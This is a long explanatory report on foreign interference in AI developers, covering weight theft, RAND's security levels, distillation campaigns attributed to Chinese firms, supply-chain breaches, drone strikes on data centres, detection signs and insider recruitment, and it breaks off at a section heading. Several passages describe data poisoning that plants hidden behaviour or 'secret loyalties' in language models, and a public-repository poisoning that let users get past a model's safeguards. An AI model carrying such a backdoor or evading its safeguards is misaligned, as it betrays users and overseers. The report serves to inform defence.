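# Foreign interference in AI development: signs, detection and response

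## What is foreign interference in AI development, and what could it target?

Foreign interference in AI development is covert or coercive action, by or for a foreign state, to steal from, influence, corrupt or disrupt a company that builds AI. Examples include hacking in from abroad to copy files, secretly working for an intelligence service while employed at the company, tampering with a model while it trains, and attacking a data centre's power supply. The main targets are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most public cases concern American developers and suspected links to China, Saudi Arabia or Iran.

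### From data to release

A frontier model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Producing them takes several steps, and at each one a foreign state could find something to steal, corrupt or stop.

Developers train AI models on text, code and images, much of it from the public web. Stealing this data gains a rival fairly little, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial sellers, as the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Corrupting the data is more serious. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns something the attacker chose, and anyone who can publish a web page can try. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment at Anthropic in which just 250 malicious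 documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

The developer's code sets out the training method and the model's architecture, which is its structure before training. The code also contains some of the company's algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes models better, and the rest is in people's heads. An engineer can steal an architecture by memorizing it, which is impossible with weights because they fill terabytes. An attacker who wants to tamper with a model may find it easier to go through the outside software that developers build on. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, says that the programs for running and monitoring training depend on many other packages. Some of these come with written warnings against use in a secure environment.

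Training also needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Nevo says the firmware on these chips, their built-in software, usually goes unaudited, so a compromised supplier could use it to do damage. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which predicts that, if American data centres were attacked, China, which makes most of their generators, transformers and similar parts, would delay replacements. This is a forecast about Chinese intentions, and such delays could also have ordinary commercial causes.

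The training run is the weeks or months of computation that sets the model's weights. RAND gives training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, so even an interruption is expensive. Someone with access could also secretly change the data or settings without stopping the run. The developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that it can use to restart the run. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. If an attacker corrupts the checkpoints, the developer may have no clean copy to restart from.

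Staff then test what the model can do and train it further to refuse dangerous requests. A spy could learn from the test results where the safeguards fail, or falsify them so that a damaged model passes. Developers also keep versions without safeguards to use in their own research. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on company security, argues that these models need stronger protection than the public product.

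Releasing a model puts it on servers that customers reach over the internet, which makes its weights harder to isolate. It also lets outsiders train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation is adversarial when it breaks the owner's rules. An attacker who only wants to stop the service can flood it with traffic.

RAND focused on a model's weights because so much of the earlier work ends up in them. They are expensive to produce, but RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A thief with a private copy escapes the owner's monitoring, and Rodriguez and Harris also cite Nevo's point that a little extra training can remove the model's refusals.

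### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort attacks by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has altered a system without permission, and availability means that the system works when people need it.

Theft, such as an intruder copying a model's weights, damages confidentiality, and the owner cannot undo it. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. One came from Meta and the other from the French company Mistral. Nothing about either leak suggests that a foreign state was involved.

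Attacks on integrity take two forms. Model sabotage makes a model worse, slower or less reliable. For instance, poisoned data might make a coding model worse at programming. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker. The simplest hidden form uses a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that writes subtly flawed software whenever it detects an American codebase. They also describe a smaller, real case from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards. A more ambitious attacker might try to give a model a "secret loyalty", so that it serves the attacker across many situations without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models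 did not yet have the awareness and independence for this, but might soon.

The two authors also thought sabotage unlikely for now. States have historically saved it for weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development, and the United States and China were not in an urgent race. Both conditions can change quickly, and the authors expect sabotage attempts if they do.

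Physical attacks mostly threaten availability, for example by cutting the power to a data centre during a training run. They can also be used for theft. RAND lists armed break-ins and military takeover among the ways to gain access to a model's weights.

Covert influence over staff doesn't fit neatly under any one of the three properties, because it can be used to attack all of them. An engineer who takes a bribe could copy weights, insert a backdoor or delete checkpoints. Such a person is an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access. A foreign state might also want to influence a company's decisions, such as whom it hires or how much it spends on security, which wouldn't require stealing or deleting any files.

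### RAND's security levels

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 routes an attacker could use to get at model weights. The routes fall into nine categories and include unpatched software, stolen passwords, wiretaps, compromised suppliers, bribery and extortion. The experts estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, which RAND labels OC1 to OC5 for "operational capacity". They judged eight routes infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

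Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker.

| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
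| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

At SL3, a company keeps its weights in a few central, closely managed places. Authorised staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company runs a programme against insider threats, sets traps for intruders and pays an elite outside team to attack it. Rodriguez and Harris use Nevo's arithmetic to explain why few people should have access. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 employees can read the weights and that each has a 98% chance of not leaking them. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be 98% sure of each.

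At SL5, a company would keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where customers are using the model. It would supervise everyone who enters, and either make its own hardware and software or get them from an extremely reliable source. RAND asks for eight independent layers of security at this level, compared with two at SL3. It wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

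The jump is large because states have means that criminals lack. One is a supply of zero-days, software flaws the maker does not yet know about. Nevo points to Chinese regulations that require researchers and organisations with a presence in China to report any flaw they find to the government, and says the government passes the flaws to its own hackers. China has historically denied accusations of cyberespionage.

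RAND's levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels measure only protection against the theft of weights, so a high rating gives no direct assurance about poisoned data or a vulnerable power supply. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent scale for integrity.

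### Where developers stand

The latest public assessment dates from 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, The Jerusalem Post). According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Faisal also quotes Anthropic's own August risk report, which put state attackers with new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards and stated that no frontier developer could meet that standard. Anthropic therefore disputes RAND's method more than its result.

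*Closing the AI Security Gap* reached a similar view by mid-2026, placing frontier developers broadly at SL3. It credits Anthropic with some measures at or near the next level, including one that lets only approved programs run and another that limits how fast data can leave the network, which matters because weights are so large. A company could suffer a lesser breach even if both measures worked. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

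Companies have begun to respond. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence services. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he is ready to wait longer if progress on safety and security falls short.

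### Why governments care, and why some people are sceptical

Companies have commercial reasons to guard their AI products, and governments have further reasons to want them protected. American officials and lawmakers fear that China could use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead over Chinese models at six to nine months and argued that even a lead of that size matters when models have advanced hacking abilities. A successful theft could quickly eliminate that lead.

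Governments also buy AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. They cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. A subverted model could slant intelligence analysis or write vulnerable software for many agencies at once.

A sceptic can reply that companies are presenting ordinary commercial rivalry as a security threat. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose progress Chhabra describes. Strider sells intelligence about such threats, and its chief executive told reporters that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. If governments accept the warnings, American developers may gain protection from cheaper foreign models and public help with their security costs. The Bulletin of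 the Atomic Scientists (2026) makes a narrower case. It warns policymakers against sorting models into good and bad by country of origin, calls restrictions on American AI exports a "highly dubious exercise", and says both countries could gain from joint work in areas such as self-driving car safety.

The sceptical view is strongest where the supposed harm is a lost lead. A stolen model loses competitive value as newer ones appear, though Nevo thinks it could still save the thief years. The view is weaker where the harm is misuse, since a model that could help someone carry out a terrible attack can still do so after a better one comes out. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Faisal cites, sees a mismatch between what developers say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. This evidence is ambiguous, because developers may be neglecting a danger they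 believe in or may believe in it less than they say.

### Three questions to keep apart

When a company suspects interference, it has to determine whether something abnormal happened, whether it was deliberate, and whether a foreign state directed it. People often confuse these questions, but the evidence for each is different.

Suppose a model comes out of training weaker than its developer expected. The developer may be able to establish that something went wrong by comparing the model with earlier ones and repeating part of the run, but the cause could be a software bug or a failing chip. Proving intent would take further evidence, such as a record of someone changing the data without permission. Even then, the culprit might be an angry employee, a criminal or an AI system acting against its instructions. Linking the act to a government requires attribution, which means judging, with a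 stated degree of confidence, who carried out an act and on whose behalf.

The poisoning of DeepSeek's training data was abnormal and deliberate, but one researcher did it alone, with no state behind it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack on a coding model that Chinese intelligence directs, but the flaws in the model's code stay within the normal range for AI-written software, and the developer notices nothing for nine months. An intelligence agency might also learn of a foreign operation against a developer before anyone at the company has seen a sign of it.

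## What outside intrusions are known, and what gave them away?

Few cases of outside interference with AI developers are publicly known, and most date from 2026. They include fake customer accounts, break-ins, poisoned software and drone strikes on data centres. Investigators have often linked these incidents to particular companies or hacking groups, but have rarely shown that a government ordered them. In some cases the intruders seem to have had no connection with any government.

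### Distillation through fake accounts

The largest campaigns on record used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This requires no break-in, because anyone with an account can ask a model questions. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, so a Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers has to hide who is asking.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

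DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest. Some of its prompts asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria, and a developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers. Others asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces material for teaching another model to reason. DeepSeek also collected inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid subjects that China censors. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and on tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps.

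The accounts came from commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

No single prompt would have exposed the campaigns. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with full reasoning, which any business might request. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic in synchronised patterns, apparently to spread a heavy load among them.

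To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three identifications. Its post describes the metadata but doesn't include it, so outsiders can't check the matches.

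Anthropic gave no start dates, so it is hard to say how long detection took. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This looks like a developer seeking the best available training data, although ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models.

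A larger case followed within months. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to a report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator, so Anthropic detected it and wrote to the senators within seven weeks of its start. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a company that examined accounts one at a time would probably have missed the campaign.

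Many people in China use unauthorised accounts simply because they want to use Claude. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that often sell access at a tenth of the official price. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a report that found vendors selling resold accounts openly on the shopping site Taobao, where the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. Anthropic therefore has to separate this traffic from a developer's data collection, and its totals depend on how accurately it does so.

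### The April memo and the September advisory

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote in a memo that foreign groups, most of them in China, were deliberately distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He acknowledged that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, but objected that their makers can sell them more cheaply and strip out safeguards. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes the culprits as "cracking into" American networks. That description is misleading for distillation, which uses the same public service as any customer and leaves no trace of a break-in.

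American agencies gave far more detail on 8 September, when the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing an advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three developers from Anthropic's February post, and dates the activity to at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train two generations of its Kimi models. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

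The advisory also challenges DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which had persuaded many investors that a frontier model could be cheap. The agencies object that this figure leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Even if they are right, distillation may not explain much of DeepSeek's success. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders struggle to measure how much a given campaign improves a model.

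Several of the techniques in the advisory are also warning signs. Operators used one account from many internet addresses and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying metadata. If a developer blocked one route, their systems automatically switched to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the operators pooled accounts and managed requests centrally. A developer that sees only its own traffic may miss a campaign that moves between services, which is one reason the agencies want companies to share what they find.

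The three agencies, which have access to secret intelligence, accused the companies of distillation but did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. The Next Web quotes their judgement that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop goes a little further, describing a practice that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage but do not direct.

The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but the two are not fully independent. OpenAI and Anthropic strongly promoted the investigation, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the agencies may have relied on the companies' own data. OpenAI had made a similar complaint to a House committee in February, alleging that DeepSeek employees had written code to harvest its models' answers and had used third-party routers to disguise their access. Just Security traces the suspicion to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people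 allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to its models.

Chinese models' own answers have occasionally provided evidence. A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts to get past the identities that several models had been trained to give. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers are weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, because the public web contains a lot of text written by American chatbots, and a developer that scrapes it may accidentally train a model to repeat their introductions.

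### China's rejection

The Chinese government has denied wrongdoing at every stage. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and American officials threatened sanctions, the Commerce Ministry replied that the charges had no evidence or legal backing. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain their quality, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

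MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which weakens the timing argument because it suggests that a developer can start collecting answers almost immediately. But producing a strong model takes more than collecting answers, so the ministry may well be right that Chinese developers could not have done it so quickly without considerable skill of their own.

The ministry responded again the day after the September advisory. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures" against any attempt to suppress Chinese companies. It also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. Chinese developers publish many of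 their models for anyone to use, so distilling one may not require any deception. Neither ministry statement addresses the American allegation about fake accounts, and the fact that distillation is common does not answer it.

A Chinese analysis from Fudan University also questions Washington's motives. It interprets the April memo as a new round of technology controls, prompted by unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Even if that explains the memo's timing, it would not rebut Anthropic's evidence about the accounts.

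### Interference or a breach of terms?

Distillation campaigns fit part of the definition of foreign interference. They were covert, since the operators used false identities and took steps to avoid detection. It is less clear whether they were theft, because the operators obtained answers from a commercial service and the main offence may have been how they used those answers. The campaigns fit least well with the requirement that a foreign state, or someone acting for it, be responsible.

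CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the campaigns as a national-security matter anyway, because each generation of distilled models lets Chinese developers lock in gains just as AI may begin to speed up AI research. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. If these accounts are right, the Chinese state benefits from distillation. But it could benefit in the same way from a company acting purely for profit, so the benefit doesn't establish who directed the campaigns. Instructions from officials, state funding for the fake accounts or a list of skills that an intelligence service wanted would be much stronger evidence of state direction.

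The law is also unclear. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. According to Just Security, courts have not yet settled whether a model's answers can count as trade secrets. It considers a charge of unauthorised access more promising, because the operators used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that current American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

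American companies disagree among themselves. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. It urged policymakers to distinguish legitimate distillation from unauthorised data collection, and to use targeted legal and commercial measures against the latter. Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's work without permission and face lawsuits over it. That is a fair challenge to their right to complain, but the accounts were still fraudulent.

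The public evidence best supports describing the campaigns as covert commercial extraction in breach of the developers' terms. A state role is possible but unproven. If evidence emerged that Beijing directed them, they would count as foreign interference, though a developer watching its traffic would see the same signs in either case.

### Stolen messages and compromised suppliers

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of the company's technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff that April but kept the news from the public and did not tell the FBI. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024),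 which carries a New York Times report.

The public learned of the breach about 15 months after the staff did, from two people who spoke to the newspaper anonymously. How OpenAI noticed the hacker remains unclear. Its conclusion about the hacker's identity may have been correct, but no law enforcement agency had the chance to check it. The company did not disclose the breach publicly because, by its account, no customer or partner information had been stolen and there was no threat to national security. By that standard, the company could keep a theft of algorithmic insights secret whenever it believed the thief was acting alone.

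More recent intruders have reached developers through their suppliers. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that helps programmers connect to AI models. One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta suspended its work with Mercor because the breach might have exposed how developers train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Press reports linked the malicious code to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

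The Mercor breach then helped a different set of people reach Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences. Members of a private group on the chat service Discord also got in on the day of the announcement in April. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model online from information about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from Mercor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes this account from Bloomberg, which broke the story.

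The group used the model regularly until at least 21 April, when Bloomberg published its report. A person familiar with the matter had given Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The intruders could use the model but are not known to have copied its weights, and they reportedly avoided using it for cyberattacks.

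No evidence connects the group to a state. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. The incident shows that amateurs could get past the restrictions, but not that Chinese intelligence tried to, and Lindner offered no direct evidence that it did.

The compromise of Axios, a software package that programmers use to send requests over the web, has a stronger link to a state. Axios has roughly 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, attackers who had taken over a lead maintainer's account released malicious versions of it. Microsoft attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls Sapphire Sleet, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*.

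An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the poisoned versions that same day. The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole it could have disguised malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published ten days later, concludes from the order and timing of events that the attackers probably did not obtain the certificate, but OpenAI replaced it anyway. The root cause was a configuration that accepted new versions automatically, with no waiting period in which others might discover a problem.

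OpenAI had begun to fix this weakness when a second attack came in May. Malware hidden in TanStack, another widely used set of software packages, infected two employees' devices that had not yet received the new settings. It searched for passwords and other credentials and took a limited number from OpenAI's code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no theft of customer data or intellectual property and doesn't name a culprit.

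These supplier attacks were broad. The North Korean hackers who poisoned Axios, a package with 100 million weekly downloads, probably did not do it just to reach OpenAI, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes the company as one of many victims. State-linked hackers did run code inside a frontier developer, but the attack is poor evidence that the state wanted anything from that developer in particular.

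### Attacks on services and data centres

Chinese developers have reported attacks too. On 27 January 2025, a week after releasing the R1 model that made it famous, DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. Chinese state media then quoted specialists at QiAnXin, a Chinese security company, who said they had traced attacking addresses to the United States.

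An internet address shows where a machine is, but the person controlling it may be somewhere else. Attackers commonly overwhelm websites using hijacked computers in many countries. DeepSeek had just gained a huge number of genuine users, who could have caused some of the disruption. The attack may well have been real, but the addresses alone don't implicate the American government. Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers would be equally weak if they rested only on addresses.

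Physical attacks are easier to notice. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones directly hit two Amazon cloud sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon. The strikes disrupted power, and water from firefighting added to the damage. It took no forensic work to see that the attacks were deliberate, and the war left little doubt that Iran was responsible. Because these were regional cloud sites, the attacks are better evidence that data centres in general are vulnerable than that Iran wanted to stop AI development.

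A covert attack on a data centre would be harder to interpret, because it might look like an ordinary equipment fault. Gladstone AI, the consultancy behind the 2025 data-centre report that TIME described, estimated that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for six months to a year. The public version withholds the method, so readers can't check the estimate. The warning is still plausible, because data centres depend on transformers and cooling equipment that can take months to replace.

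### The signs defenders look for

Stealing a model's weights means moving a very large file, so unusual outbound traffic is among the most useful signs of theft. A server that stores weights normally has little reason to send data outside the company. Defenders record how much data each machine usually sends, where it goes and when, then investigate anything unusual, such as a large overnight upload to an unfamiliar address.

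A cap on outbound traffic gives them more time. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| Outbound speed | Calculation | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 8 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 8,000 seconds | About 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds | About 93 days |

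A thief could finish before the morning shift arrives at the higher speed, but the company would have three months to notice at the lower one. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would halve both times, though it would probably reduce the model's quality somewhat. The cap also has to cover every route out of the network, or the thief can split the file between several.

Such a cap still leaves room for customer traffic, because text is small. If a token takes up about four bytes, one megabit a second is enough to send customers roughly 30,000 tokens a second. For the same reason, the cap does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. A ten-megabyte collection of research notes could be sent out in 80 seconds, and the messages stolen from OpenAI in 2023 could have passed through unnoticed. The cap also can't stop distillation, which trains another model on answers the developer itself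 sends out.

Misused credentials are another sign. An intruder with a valid password may look like an employee, but the login might come from a new country, or the account might start reading files its owner has never needed. CrowdStrike, which sells software to detect such behaviour, reported that 79% of its detections in 2024 involved no malware. It also found that criminal intruders took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another. The figures come from the company's own customers and investigations and help advertise its products, so they may not apply to AI developers. If the speed is even roughly right, an intruder could break in, move across the network and copy an uncapped model within a few hours.

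Defenders also plant decoys, such as a file that appears to contain model weights or a password that opens nothing useful. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them, so an alert from a decoy deserves more attention than most alerts. A curious employee or an automated backup might still open the file and set off a false alarm. A careful spy who knows the company's habits may avoid the decoys.

Altered firmware is harder to detect because it runs beneath the programs that usually look for intruders. A company can calculate a digital fingerprint of the firmware on each chip and compare it with the fingerprint of an approved version. A mismatch may be the result of tampering or just a failed update. The check would also miss malicious code that a supplier had built into the approved version.

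### Has a state sabotaged a training run?

None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of a state sabotaging a frontier training run. Banerjee and Aarne illustrated the danger with an imagined operation.

How much reassurance this offers depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If five attacks had taken place, each with an independent 50% chance of coming to light, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 3%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 59%.

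Crude sabotage is probably closer to the first case, because a destroyed data centre or a run halted for weeks would involve many employees, suppliers and investors, some of whom would talk. Subtle sabotage is closer to the second, because the developer might mistake it for a bug, and an intelligence agency that knew better might keep quiet to protect its sources. Even a company that recognised an attack might say nothing, as OpenAI did in 2023. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence that states have not been wrecking training runs frequently, but weak evidence that no state has quietly tampered with a model.

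The table lists the main incidents by date.

| Incident | How it came to light | Time taken | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | Anonymous sources told the press | About 15 months from staff announcement to publication | None known |
| DeepSeek service, January 2025 | DeepSeek announced attacks and limited registrations | Almost immediate | Weak: Chinese specialists cited US addresses |
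| Distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed February 2026 | Repetitive prompts from coordinated accounts | Start dates unpublished; MiniMax caught mid-campaign | US agencies allege likely government awareness; China rejects the charges |
| Amazon sites in the Gulf, March 2026 | Visible damage | Immediate | Strong: Iran, in open war |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Company confirmed a breach through LiteLLM | Weeks | None known; criminal group suspected |
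| Axios package at OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI review during a widely reported attack | Ten days to disclosure | Microsoft blames North Korean hackers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A source showed Bloomberg the access | Under three weeks | None known |
| Distillation by Alibaba, April to June 2026 | Anthropic's letter to senators | Within seven weeks | As for the other distillation campaigns |
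| TanStack packages at OpenAI, May 2026 | Malicious activity on two devices | Unpublished | OpenAI named no culprit |

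## How would an infiltrator on the staff be noticed?

One member of the Discord group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview worked for an Anthropic contractor, and so was partly an insider. A foreign state could deliberately acquire an insider at a developer by getting its own person hired or by recruiting someone who already works there. Such an insider has a valid password and a reason to be in the building, and spends most of the day doing ordinary work. The signs are small departures from that work, and nearly all can have innocent explanations.

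### How states gain insiders

Placement means sending someone to apply for a job. The candidate may have real degrees and skills, so an employer checking the application may find nothing false in it. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, secretly gathered background reports on American engineers and scientists for China's Ministry of State Security. He then enlisted in the US Army Reserve and denied on a security form that he had had contact with a foreign government. Investigators could disprove this because they had found his messages to his handler, but an employer with only the form would have had no reason to doubt him.

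More often, a state approaches someone who already has access. In 2014 and 2015, a Saudi official cultivated two Twitter employees. One, Ahmad Abouammo, received a luxury watch and $200,000, and a San Francisco jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors accuse the other, an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts without a business reason. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him. Twitter couldn't have seen the money, which went through a bank account in Lebanon, but the searches took place on its own systems.

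An approach can also look like a career opportunity. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same Chinese ministry, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give an expenses-paid talk at a university in Nanjing in 2017, and later asked for technical details of the company's engines. The first request in such cases is usually harmless. An employer might notice an undeclared trip, an outside job or company documents on a laptop taken abroad, but thousands of engineers travel to conferences and talk to recruiters for ordinary reasons.

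Pressure on relatives probably leaves the fewest visible signs. An employee might receive a call from a frightened parent and start copying documents the same week, without any payment or change of career. A manager might notice that the employee seemed anxious. Otherwise the company depends on the employee to report the threat, which few people will do if they expect to lose their job because of where their family lives.

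False remote workers are easier to detect. North Korea has placed many people in American technology jobs under stolen identities, mainly to earn wages for the state. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home so that the worker appears to be in the country. In July 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. The employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and the company isolated it about 25 minutes after the first alert. KnowBe4 would have had less to notice if the worker had been more patient. Other signs include a last-minute change of delivery address, remote-control software on a new laptop, and several employees whose computers all connect from one house.

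### Why a conversation can be worth stealing

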